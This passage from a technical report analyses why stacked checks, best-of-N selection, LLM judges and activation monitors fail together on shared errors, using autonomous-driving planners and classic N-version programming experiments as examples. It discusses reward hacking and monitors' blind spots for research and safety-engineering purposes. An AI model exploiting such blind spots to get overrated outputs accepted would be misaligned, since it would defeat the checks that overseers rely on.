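If one check with a 1% false-accept rate is too weak, a developer could add more checks and use only candidates that pass all of them. A check here means any decision to accept or reject a candidate, whether by a learned scorer or an explicit rule. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, works out the effect of requiring several checks when their errors are independent.

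The odds that a candidate is correct are the probability that it is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong, so p = 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. Correct candidates pass a check at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. Each acceptance therefore multiplies the odds by t/f, which Aksu calls the verification odds law. In the running example t/f is 95, so passing one check raises the odds to 9,405 to 1, which matches the error rate of about 1 in 10,000 found earlier.

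A second independent check with the same error rates would raise the odds to about 890,000 to 1, a third to 85 million to 1 and a fourth to 8 billion to 1. Four such checks would do better than a single check with a false-accept rate of 1 in 10 million. Together they would reject only about 19% of correct candidates, and the planner could draw replacements.

By this arithmetic, extra checks can achieve very high reliability, provided they are independent in a strong sense. When a candidate is wrong, its acceptance by one check must not make the next check any more likely to accept it. Aksu also proves that checks using the same evidence cannot together beat the best decision that the evidence allows. If glare has removed the cyclist from the camera image, a fourth network examining that image has no more information about the cyclist than the first three.

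### When the same errors pass every check

Suppose a check examines 100 wrong trajectories. Ninety are obviously wrong, and it accepts each with probability 10%. The other ten are subtly wrong, and it accepts each with probability 90%. The average false-accept rate is 18%.

The first check accepts about 18 errors, nine of each kind. Half of these are subtle, so the second check accepts half of them, leaving nine. The third accepts 82% of those, leaving about 7.4. Someone who measured the 18% acceptance rate on the first check and assumed the checks were independent would expect only 0.6 errors to remain after all three.

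Han (2026) gives a general theory of this effect in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. Each wrong candidate has its own false-accept rate, α, and the share of errors that survive k checks is the average of αᵏ. The independence calculation instead raises the average α to the power k, which underestimates this share whenever α varies and there are two or more checks.

Han first considers checks that never reject a correct candidate. Each independent check adds the same amount to the log-odds. When α varies, however, each check adds less than the one before, because the remaining errors are increasingly those that the checks are bad at detecting. The curve of log-odds against the number of checks is therefore concave.

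Han illustrates the difference with a synthetic example. Half of the original candidates are correct, and the average false-accept rate is 30%. Two verdicts on the same wrong candidate have a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means they are independent and 1 means they always agree.

| Number of checks | Accepted candidates that are wrong, assuming independence | Accepted candidates that are wrong, with correlation |
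|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

With ten checks, the independence calculation predicts about six failures per million accepted candidates. The correlated model predicts 18,000 per million, about 3,000 times as many. The two calculations agree for a single check, so a developer who tested only one check would not discover this difference.

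In this example, the error remaining after k correlated checks eventually falls in proportion to k to the power −1.63, so doubling the number of checks only divides the error by about three. Reducing the error from the same starting point to one in a billion would take 18 independent checks but about 300,000 correlated ones.

Even that would be impossible if the checks had a true blind spot, a group of errors that they accept every time. Suppose the planner is right 99% of the time and 1% of its errors fall in the blind spot. Even if the checks caught every other error, about one candidate in 10,000 would be wrong and still accepted. This is Han's blind-spot ceiling, and it does not depend on the number of checks. An error rate of one in a billion would require a blind spot containing no more than about one in 10 million of the planner's errors.

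A blind spot is also hard to measure. Han shows that two verdicts on each wrong candidate are enough to estimate the correlation, given enough candidates, but estimating the ceiling takes far more verdicts per candidate. Han simulated two sets of checks. One always accepted a particular tenth of the errors, which capped reliability at 91%. The other accepted those errors 97% of the time, so reliability could in principle approach 100%. The results were nearly indistinguishable with five verdicts per error, and the difference became clear only with 50. The wrong candidates must also come from the generator the checks will work with, since checks can perform well on artificial errors and badly on the ones that generator tends to make.

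### When extra checks do harm

Real checks also reject some correct candidates, and they may reject certain kinds repeatedly. For example, a selector trained on cautious driving might nearly always reject a correct but unusual swerve. Han extends the model by letting the true-accept rate vary as well. In one example, the checks accept 67% of correct candidates and 30% of wrong ones on average. The share of accepted candidates that are correct rises from 69% after one check to 79% after five, then falls to 62% after 20. By then, the remaining wrong candidates nearly always pass, while each further check still removes a substantial share of the correct ones.

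Developers can also combine checks by majority vote instead of requiring them all to accept. Iyengar shows that a vote lowers the ceiling if it increases the false-accept rate by a larger factor than the true-accept rate. This can happen when most checks are likely to accept the same wrong candidates, because the majority is then almost certain to accept them. Correlated checks also provide less information than the same number of independent checks. By Aksu's formula, if the correlation between votes is 0.1, the result of a vote among a thousand checks varies about as much as that of a vote among ten independent ones.

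Han's theory simplifies by using a single number for each error, α, to represent everything the checks have in common. Once α is fixed, their verdicts are independent. This simplification suits repeated runs of one scorer, or several scorers with similar training. It is less suitable for a camera network, a radar and an explicit stopping-distance rule, because each would need its own false-accept rate for each kind of error. Yet Han mainly recommends checks that differ in this way, so the theory is least exact for the designs Han recommends. Han also tested it only on simulated data. The 1.8% figure therefore shows how wrong the independence assumption can be at a moderate correlation, but it is not an estimate for any vehicle.

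### Why ranking favours overrated candidates

Best-of-N never rejects a candidate outright, and a trajectory can rank first either because it is good or because the scorer overrates it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which several evaluators judge the same item and any bias is common to all of them. The highest judgement is then the one with the largest error, an effect economists call the winner's curse.

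The same thing happens when a scorer rates 16 equally good trajectories. Suppose each has a true quality of 80 and the scoring errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. The highest score will average about 89 with 16 trajectories and about 92 with 64. The overestimate grows slowly because the expected maximum of N standard normal errors is at most the square root of 2 ln N, a bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses in its analysis of best-of-N.

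If the trajectories do differ in quality, picking the one with the highest score improves quality, but the score overstates the improvement. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula that separates the real gain from the overestimate. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 3 and the scoring error a standard deviation of 4. The scores then have a standard deviation of 5, and true quality accounts for 36% of their variance. The best of 16 scores is about 8.8 points above the average, but only 36% of that, or 3.2 points, is a gain in true quality. With 64 trajectories, the best score is 11.7 points above the average and the real gain is 4.2.

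Under these assumptions, drawing more candidates still improves the trajectory that the car follows, but the winning score becomes a worse guide to that trajectory's quality. If the car uses its fallback whenever the winning score is below a fixed threshold, it will do so less often as N increases, partly because the errors in the winning scores grow.

A scorer's errors do not always affect its choices. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a scorer that adds the same constant to every candidate's correct score, which makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking perfect. Errors lead to wrong choices when the scorer overrates particular kinds of wrong candidate enough to rank them first.

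An invented example shows how this can happen. In it, 90% of a planner's trajectories are safe, 9.5% are obviously bad and receive low scores, and 0.5% are dangerous but receive the highest scores. A trajectory in the last group might drive through the position of an undetected cyclist and score higher than braking because it makes more progress. The scorer ranks the safe trajectory higher in 95% of comparisons between a safe trajectory and an unsafe one of either kind, so it would look good in an ordinary test.

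Best-of-N returns an obviously bad trajectory only if all N are obviously bad, which quickly becomes very unlikely as N grows. But it returns an overrated trajectory whenever at least one of the N is overrated.

| Candidates drawn | Unsafe trajectory chosen (obviously bad or dangerous) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% |
| 3 | 1.6% |
| 16 | 7.7% |
| 64 | 27.4% |

The error rate is lowest with three candidates, and with 22 or more the car would be safer following a single random trajectory. The score keeps rising with N while true quality falls, which machine learning researchers call *over-optimisation* or *reward hacking*.

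For certification, a much rarer error that the selector overrates is more worrying. If one trajectory in a million is dangerous but receives the top score, best-of-16 chooses such a trajectory about 16 times in a million, while almost eliminating the common, obvious errors. On a benchmark of 12,000 scenes, the average score would improve sharply, and there is about an 82% chance that none of these dangerous trajectories would appear. The planner would look safer on the benchmark even though its rarest and possibly worst failure had become 16 times as frequent.

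### What decides whether more candidates help

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct candidate and the highest-scoring wrong one. With few candidates, the outcome depends largely on the average scores of the correct and wrong candidates. With many, it depends on the extreme scores, so a wrong candidate can win even if wrong candidates score lower on average, provided that their scores are more spread out.

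When both sets of scores follow bell curves, Yano and colleagues estimate that wrong candidates catch up at about

N* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

Suppose the standard deviations are 1 for correct candidates and 1.5 for wrong ones. If correct candidates score 2 points higher on average, N* is about 3,000. If they score only 1 point higher, it is about 7. The formula is approximate, particularly for small N, but a modest loss of accuracy in the scorer can make a previously safe number of candidates harmful. Yano and colleagues also scored language models' answers to mathematics and programming problems. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and this combination leads to an eventual decline.

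Stronger selection does not always lower true quality, however. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four possible patterns as selection becomes stronger: true quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) looked for declines using 13 learned scorers on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In six of the 65 combinations of scorer and task, all in programming, the top-scoring eighth of answers had a smaller share correct than the whole pool. Selection with one of these scorers was most accurate with two candidates and 5.9 percentage points less accurate with 32. None of the tasks involved driving.

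Gui and colleagues also explain why ordinary tests of a scorer can miss the problem. With 64 candidates, the selected candidate comes from the highest-scoring 1% of outputs almost half the time. A defect confined to that 1% can therefore dominate the system's behaviour while hardly affecting the scorer's average accuracy.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, connect ranking to the ceiling for accept-or-reject selectors. Engineers can turn any scorer into such a selector by setting a minimum score. Raising the minimum lowers both t and f, and plotting t against f gives the scorer's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-N, with unlimited candidates, reaches the same limit as drawing until a candidate passes an ever stricter minimum. This limit is the earlier ceiling, pt/(pt + (1 − p)f), with t/f measured at the strictest end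 of the curve. If t/f is 95 there, a planner that is right 99% of the time again ends up with an error rate of about 1 in 10,000. The error disappears only if some minimum lets through correct candidates and no wrong ones.

In the invented example, the strictest threshold accepts only overrated trajectories, so the ratio t/f is zero and, with enough candidates, the car would always choose a dangerous one. Dorner and colleagues show that, for a fixed question with right and wrong answers, more candidates can reduce accuracy only if the ROC curve is not concave. In practice, a non-concave curve means that at some point a stricter threshold makes the accepted candidates worse.

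A scorer's accuracy with a few candidates is not enough to predict its accuracy with many. Dorner and colleagues prove that for almost any scorer and any number of candidates tested, there are other scorers with practically the same accuracy up to that number whose accuracy with unlimited candidates is 0% or 100%. Their theorem does not cover scorers whose own accuracy approaches 100%. The effect was milder in their experiment on a school mathematics question, where several scorers performed almost identically with up to three answers and then diverged.

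Gui and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about finite pools of candidates. A defect in the top thousandth of scores has little effect until the pool approaches 1,000 candidates, and no test on a pool of a given size can guarantee that accuracy keeps rising in larger pools. If a developer tests a planner with 16 candidates and later uses 64 because faster hardware allows it, the original tests do not show that the new version is at least as safe.

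## Do generators and selectors fail on the same inputs?

A selector can have a low false-accept rate on errors in general and still accept most of the errors its own generator makes. Software engineers faced the same problem much earlier with *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the answer that most versions give. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), which revisits the method for programs written by AI, credits it to Chen and Avizienis, who adapted it from redundant hardware. Like Mobileye's theorem, N-version programming relies on failures being independent.

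### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already passed several million tests.

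Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

The overlap varied widely from pair to pair. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them too. Version 24, also from Irvine, was right on all 323, so using it to check version 8 would have exposed every error. Version 20 could have exposed an error only by giving a different wrong answer. Engineers could not have predicted how large this difference was from the checkers' overall failure rates, which were 936 per million for version 20 and 260 per million for version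 24.

Many of the joint failures came from misconceptions that several programmers shared. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision. This mistake made each of their versions fail between 71 and 206 times, but two or more of them failed together only eight times. Other programmers forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. A shared mistake can therefore produce almost no overlap in failures or complete overlap, depending on the rest of the program.

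Redundancy still reduced failures. The average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, while the average majority vote among three versions failed on 0.004%, about 18 times less often. If failures had been independent, the vote would have failed about once in a million inputs, more than 30 times less often than it did. How often versions fail on the same input matters more for a selector. According to the published counts, when one version was wrong, another version picked at random was also wrong about 1.8% of the time, compared with 0.05% under independence.

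### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that the experiment had not used N-version programming properly. They said the students had followed no common development standards, that 200 tests were too few, and that such a small problem left little room for different solutions. In their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), teams wrote a flight-control program in six programming languages. The teams removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair was identical.

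Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), answered that the students had tested their programs before the 200 tests were run. Those tests served only to screen the programs. The programs also failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not show whether failures are independent, and UCLA had not tested for independence. The longer UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which arguably left its teams less freedom.

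Their strongest evidence was a replication by a NASA-led group that included Kelly. The group collected the same kind of data on 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

The critics were right that the experiment was narrow, and Knight and Leveson had written in 1986 that the result might not extend to other programs. Bishop (1995) adds in *Review of Software Design Diversity* that the missile program may be close to a worst case, because its logic hides many internal errors. Suppose two programs each compute some condition wrongly on one input in 100, independently of each other, but the condition affects the output on only 1% of inputs. Each program then visibly fails on one input in 10,000. Both visibly fail on one input in a million, rather than the one in 100 million given by multiplying their visible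 failure rates, because the condition matters on the same inputs for both.

Driving probably works the same way. A planner and a scorer may both get a cyclist's position wrong quite often, but the error leads to a bad trajectory only when the cyclist is near the car's path, which is true for both components at the same time.

Extra versions also help much more in some projects than in others. Bishop reports that voting among three versions reduced the average failure rate by a factor of only about 4 in the NASA experiment, where many programmers misunderstood the specification in the same way. (The average rates Knight and Leveson quote for that experiment imply a factor of 30, but Bishop's estimate is corrected for statistical bias.) In a later flight-control experiment with better specifications and more testing, the factor was about 13.

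### Why separate development is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that failures in programs written by separate teams overlap even if the teams have no contact, because some inputs are harder than others and the programs tend to fail on the hard ones.

Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on it. Two separately developed programs both fail on that particular input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that occur in use, the probability that both fail is

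E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the square of the average failure rate, which is what we would get if failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which cannot be negative. Eckhardt and Lee prove that failures are independent only if every input that occurs in practice is equally difficult.

Suppose two companies use the same method to train separate networks to detect pedestrians in camera images, and that only darkness makes a scene hard.

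| Scenes | Share of scenes | One network misses the pedestrian | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 99% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Night | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| All | 100% | 0.199% | 0.0101% |

If the misses were independent, both networks would miss the pedestrian in 4 scenes in a million. The variance of the difficulty adds 97 in a million, so the real rate is 101 in a million, about 25 times as high. Almost all of these joint misses occur in the 1% of scenes that are dark.

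*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains the result by treating one failure as evidence about the other. If the first network misses a pedestrian, the scene is probably a hard one, so in the example the second network's chance of missing the pedestrian rises from 0.2% to 5%. A developer who used the second network as a selector and measured its false-accept rate over ordinary scenes would underestimate how often it accepts the first network's misses by a factor of 25.

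On the hardest inputs, adding versions can make failure more likely. If each version has a 70% chance of failing on some input, a majority vote of three has a 78% chance of failing on it.

The model describes an average over all the programs that teams might have written, so a particular pair can be much better or worse, as versions 20 and 24 were. It is also of little use for predicting a new system's reliability because, as Littlewood and colleagues point out, estimating θ for a single input would take many separately developed programs, which no manufacturer has.

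### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the teams find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop this assumption and let teams use different methods, so that each method has its own difficulty function. For methods A and B, the probability that both fail becomes

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

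The covariance replaces the variance and, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the pair fails less often than two independent components would. If the covariance is positive, the situation that Eckhardt and Lee describe is still the worst case, according to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*.

Suppose a radar system replaces one of the camera networks in the example. Darkness does not affect the radar, but daytime clutter does, so it misses 0.2% of pedestrians by day and 0.1% at night. Its average miss rate is 0.199%, the same as that of the camera it replaces. Yet the radar and the remaining camera both miss the pedestrian in only 3 scenes in a million, down from 101 with two cameras and slightly fewer than the 4 expected if their misses were independent.

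Such negative dependence does occur. Bishop describes a follow-up to an experiment in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote a nuclear reactor protection program. The researchers switched on individual faults in pairs of programs and compared the rate at which both failed to the product of their separate failure rates. The joint rate was far above the product for some pairs and far below it for others. In one kind of negatively dependent pair, one program's fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other's could only produce a wrong 0, so the two were never wrong on the same input. A planner that tends to set off too early and a checker that tends to stop the car too often would complement each other in the same way.

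### Language models choose the same wrong answers

Language models provide far more data than the software experiments did, because hundreds of them have answered the same public test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, where questions have more options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

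Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and people would probably also agree on wrong answers more often than chance. But a system that accepts an answer because two models agree on it will accept a shared error whatever the reason for the agreement.

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models. Some of the effect of accuracy may arise because a larger share of a more accurate model's errors fall on hard questions. In the pedestrian example, if both cameras missed half as many pedestrians in daytime, the chance that one misses a pedestrian whom the other has missed would rise from 5.1% to 6.7%, because a larger share of the remaining misses would happen in the dark.

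Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how this similarity affects learned scorers. They had 39 models answer 8,707 questions, first as multiple choice and then in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each pair of models' mistakes were, after adjusting for accuracy. Nine language models then acted as judges and marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

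All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Part of that correlation reflects real quality, but when Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained for every judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the small Qwen model 41%.

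Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had one model judge another's answers by comparing them with its own. The judge overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and it underrated stronger models because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. They recommend calibrating the error rates for each pair of judge and model against known correct answers. By the same logic, a driving scorer's false-accept rate depends on the planner it is scoring, so a rate measured with one planner cannot be assumed to hold for another.

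### Panels and self-checks

If one judge shares some of the generator's errors, a developer might consult several. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people served as the correct one. Kohli measured the correlation between the errors of every pair of judges and converted the average, ρ, into an effective number of independent votes:

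effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With k = 9 judges and ρ = 0.39, the result is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

On the main dataset, the panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for nine independent judges. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

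Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since the 100 people often disagreed too. But Kohli found that human disagreement about each item explained only 7% of the shortfall on the main dataset, or 13.5% with a finer grouping. The models often fail together on items that people find clear. A developer who looks for shared failures only in scenes that seem difficult to a human driver could therefore miss many of them.

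Panels can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that a panel of 21 judges checking product descriptions outperformed each of its members, even though it supplied only about 2.6 effective votes.

The simplest selector is the generator itself, asked to check its own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted the same errors in the user's message or in the model's own partly written answer, and measured how often 14 models still reached the right result. On average, success was 64.5% lower when the error appeared to be the model's own. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80 of 100 errors in the user's message would recover from only about 28 of the same errors in its own text. The models had the knowledge to correct these errors but did not use it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89% of the gap.

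Tsui's test with natural errors suggests that running the check separately from the generator does not solve most of the problem, although the previous result could suggest that it does. When models were shown errors that they had made themselves and left uncorrected, now presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. If an uncorrected error counts as an accepted one, the false-accept rate of such a self-check is between 89% and 96%. The models may have lacked the knowledge to spot many of these errors, in which case changing how the check is run would not help.

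### When errors are rare, a small correlation matters more

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge the same factual claims. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance. In the experiments, which covered 15 models and five datasets, the two terms were roughly equal because error rates were high. When errors are rare, the second term can be much larger than the first. If both models are wrong 10% of the time, a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint error rate, from 1% to 1.9%. If both are wrong once in 10,000 times, the same correlation raises the joint rate about a thousandfold, from one in 100 million to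 about one in 100,000.

Safety claims about cars and aircraft concern rare errors, so a correlation between two components' errors that looks negligible on a benchmark could cancel nearly all the benefit of adding the second component. If each component errs on one input in 10,000, the correlation must be well below 0.0001 to get the full benefit of independence, and ordinary benchmarks are far too small to measure it that precisely.

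Gorbett and colleagues also tested monitors that read a model's internal activations instead of its written answer. Some of the trajectory scorers described earlier use a planner's activations similarly. For a pair of models, these monitors reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. This reduction came from greater accuracy, as the monitors' errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers (0.28 against 0.25). Disagreement between two monitors exposed only about 40% of the more accurate monitor's errors.

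They then trained a detector to find the false claims among those both monitors had accepted. On familiar datasets, it ranked a false claim as more suspicious than a true one 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On datasets it had not seen in training, that fell to 64–66%. A vehicle monitor with the same weakness would work best on the kinds of failure its developers already knew about.

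### From text to cameras and radar

These numbers do not transfer directly to vehicles. The language models were wrong on about a third of Kohli's items, while a usable driving system has to be right nearly all the time. Its rare errors may also have other causes. Language models learn from much the same public text and read the same words when they judge an answer, but driving companies have private recordings, and a radar receives different physical information from a camera.

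The mechanism behind the overlap does transfer to vehicles and aircraft, because Eckhardt and Lee's result holds for any components that find the same inputs hard. Driving scenes differ greatly in difficulty, and some causes of difficulty affect several sensors at once. For example, a parked van can hide a cyclist from both a camera and a lidar. In aviation, a runway sign missing from the training images of two networks is likely to be hard for both. Vehicle software can also add overlap by sharing components, as when *DriveVer* reused a planner's image encoder.

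There is less direct evidence from perception. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) lists six ways to build redundant perception, from a single network with a single sensor to a separate committee of networks for each sensor. Its preliminary results indicate that the errors of perception networks can remain dependent even if the networks use different sources of data. But the results do not directly apply to sensors as different as camera, lidar and radar, so they do not show how much a design like Mobileye's gains from redundancy.

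For images, the rate of joint failure also depends on whether failures are counted by image or by object. Suppose a street scene contains a pedestrian and a cyclist, and one network misses only the pedestrian while the other misses only the cyclist. Both networks have failed on the image, but they have no missed object in common, so a system that brakes for anything either network detects would respond to both people. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) extends two existing reliability measures from whole images to individual objects for this kind of system. For a trajectory selector, the count should include only objects that the candidate trajectory might hit.

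### How much do the remedies reduce shared failures?

Developers can make a selector differ from its generator in its sensors, training data, architecture or task. The measured effects of these differences are mostly modest, and most were observed in language models and ordinary software.

| Change | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Judges from different model families (*SynthAVE*) | Error correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.53 within a family |
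| Monitors on models from different families (Gorbett and colleagues) | Error correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36; both accept a false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% |
| The same comparison with another type of monitor (Gorbett and colleagues) | Error correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.42; both accept a false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 8.4% |
| Models from different companies (Kim and colleagues) | Same wrong answer 2 to 7 percentage points less often |
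| Models with different architectures (Kim and colleagues) | Same wrong answer about 8 percentage points less often |
| Running a program again on a slightly altered input (Littlewood and colleagues) | The failure recurs 0% to 99% of the time, depending on the fault |

A different architecture or supplier lowers the correlation only a little. The panel of 21 judges in *SynthAVE* would have supplied 2.7 effective votes if all of them had been as correlated as judges from different families, and 1.8 if all had been as correlated as judges from the same family.

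Gorbett and colleagues' results also show why a developer choosing a selector should compare how often each candidate and the generator are both wrong, rather than relying on correlation alone. A component that differs more from the generator may also be less accurate. If a generator and a selector are each wrong 10% of the time with a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong 4.2% of the time. Replacing the selector with one that has a correlation of 0.26 but is wrong 15% of the time leaves that rate almost unchanged, at 4.3%.

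The last row of the table applies directly to sampling. Littlewood and colleagues cite an experiment in which Ammann and Knight reran the missile programs on slightly changed versions of inputs that had made them fail. For some faults the retry always worked, and for others it almost never did. Drawing another trajectory for the same scene is a similar retry, which helps if the first sample was unlucky but not if the vehicle failed to detect a cyclist.

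Using different sensors for the generator and selector has the best physical rationale for reducing shared failures. The benefit could be very large, as in the camera and radar example, but that example used invented miss rates. The benefit also depends on how the selector uses the second sensor. If the system merges camera and radar data into one list of objects and passes it to both the planner and the checker, both will miss any cyclist left off the list.

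Training the generator and selector on different data should help when their shared errors come from gaps in the recordings, but it will not help with scenes that are hard for any network, such as one with a pedestrian in dark clothing at the edge of the headlights.

Giving the selector a different task from the generator removes some shared errors. A checker that calculates stopping distance has no learned preference for making progress, so it cannot share a planner's tendency to drive too close to the vehicle ahead. It can still share the planner's errors about where that vehicle is, and both can rely on the same mistaken requirement. In one reactor experiment that Bishop reviews, the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Most coding mistakes had been found by then, while errors in the specification looked correct to everyone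 who relied on it. A planner and a scorer that learn to imitate the same recorded drivers have a similar weakness if those drivers rarely met an emergency.

Aircraft makers have drawn different conclusions from this kind of evidence. Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus used separately developed software versions in its A320, A330 and A340 families, though certification did not depend on them. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because separating the teams would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistaken requirements. Both companies used more than one type of processor.

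### Measuring overlap on the generator's own errors

To measure how many of a planner's own errors a selector would miss, a developer has to run the planner on scenes that represent its operational design domain, identify the wrong trajectories independently of both the planner and the selector, and count how many of them the selector accepts.

Artificial errors are easier to obtain but can understate the false-accept rate many times over. Suppose a selector accepts 10 of 1,000 trajectories that engineers have bent into obstacles, and 40 of 200 trajectories that the planner got wrong. Its false-accept rate is 1% on the artificial errors and 20% on the real ones. If the planner is wrong in 1% of scenes, the car would follow a wrong trajectory in one scene in 500, but the artificial errors would suggest one in 10,000.

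How the developer identifies wrong trajectories matters just as much. If the labels come from the same perception network that the planner uses, a trajectory through an undetected cyclist counts as correct, and the worst shared errors never enter the sample. Comparing the planner's output with the selector's has the same flaw, because the two can also agree when both are wrong. Useful labels might come from lidar that neither component uses, from people reviewing the recordings, or from a simulator that records the true position of every object.

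Gorbett and colleagues detected some shared errors without labels by giving two models pairs of contradictory claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. On three of their datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted in their written answers were false, and the test could prove that at least 2% to 11% were. It gives only a minimum because it misses cases where both models accept a false claim and reject the claim that contradicts it. A developer could therefore use such a test to show that two models' errors overlap, but not to rule out overlap.

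The unit of counting should be the scene or the whole episode, not the individual trajectory. If sixteen trajectories pass through the same undetected cyclist, they all result from one perception error, and a selector that accepts all of them has failed once. Each type of error should also be counted separately, because Han's blind-spot ceiling depends on the type that the selector always accepts, and an average across types can hide it.

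The choice of summary figure can also change the conclusion. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) uses redundancy effectiveness, the share of the improvement expected under independence that voting achieves. Knight and Leveson's three-version systems failed more than 30 times as often as independence predicts, yet a similar calculation for their programs gives about 95%, which makes dependence seem unimportant. Both figures are correct, because nearly all of the expected improvement comes from removing the frequent failures, and the rare ones that remain barely affect the percentage. The ratio of failure rates is the relevant figure for certification.

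Even if the sample is good and the selector rejects the planner's errors in all of 300 separate scenes, the developer can be 95% confident only that the selector's false-accept rate is below about 1%. Finding 300 scenes with errors takes about 30,000 scenes if the planner is wrong in one scene in 100, and about 30 million if it is wrong in one in 100,000.

The measurement also stops being valid when the generator changes, particularly if the developer has used the selector to improve it. Suppose a planner is wrong in 1% of scenes and the selector accepts a fifth of those errors, so the car follows a wrong trajectory in 0.2% of scenes. The developer then retrains the planner until it no longer makes any of the errors that the selector rejects. The planner is now wrong in only 0.2% of scenes, but the selector accepts all the remaining errors, so the car still follows a wrong trajectory in 0.2%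 of scenes, with or without the selector.

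## When can a verified checker carry the safety argument?

If a checker's guarantee holds for any trajectory, the developer does not have to remeasure the false-accept rate after every change to the generator. The generator can then be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify, and the safety argument depends on the checker, the fallback and the information they use.

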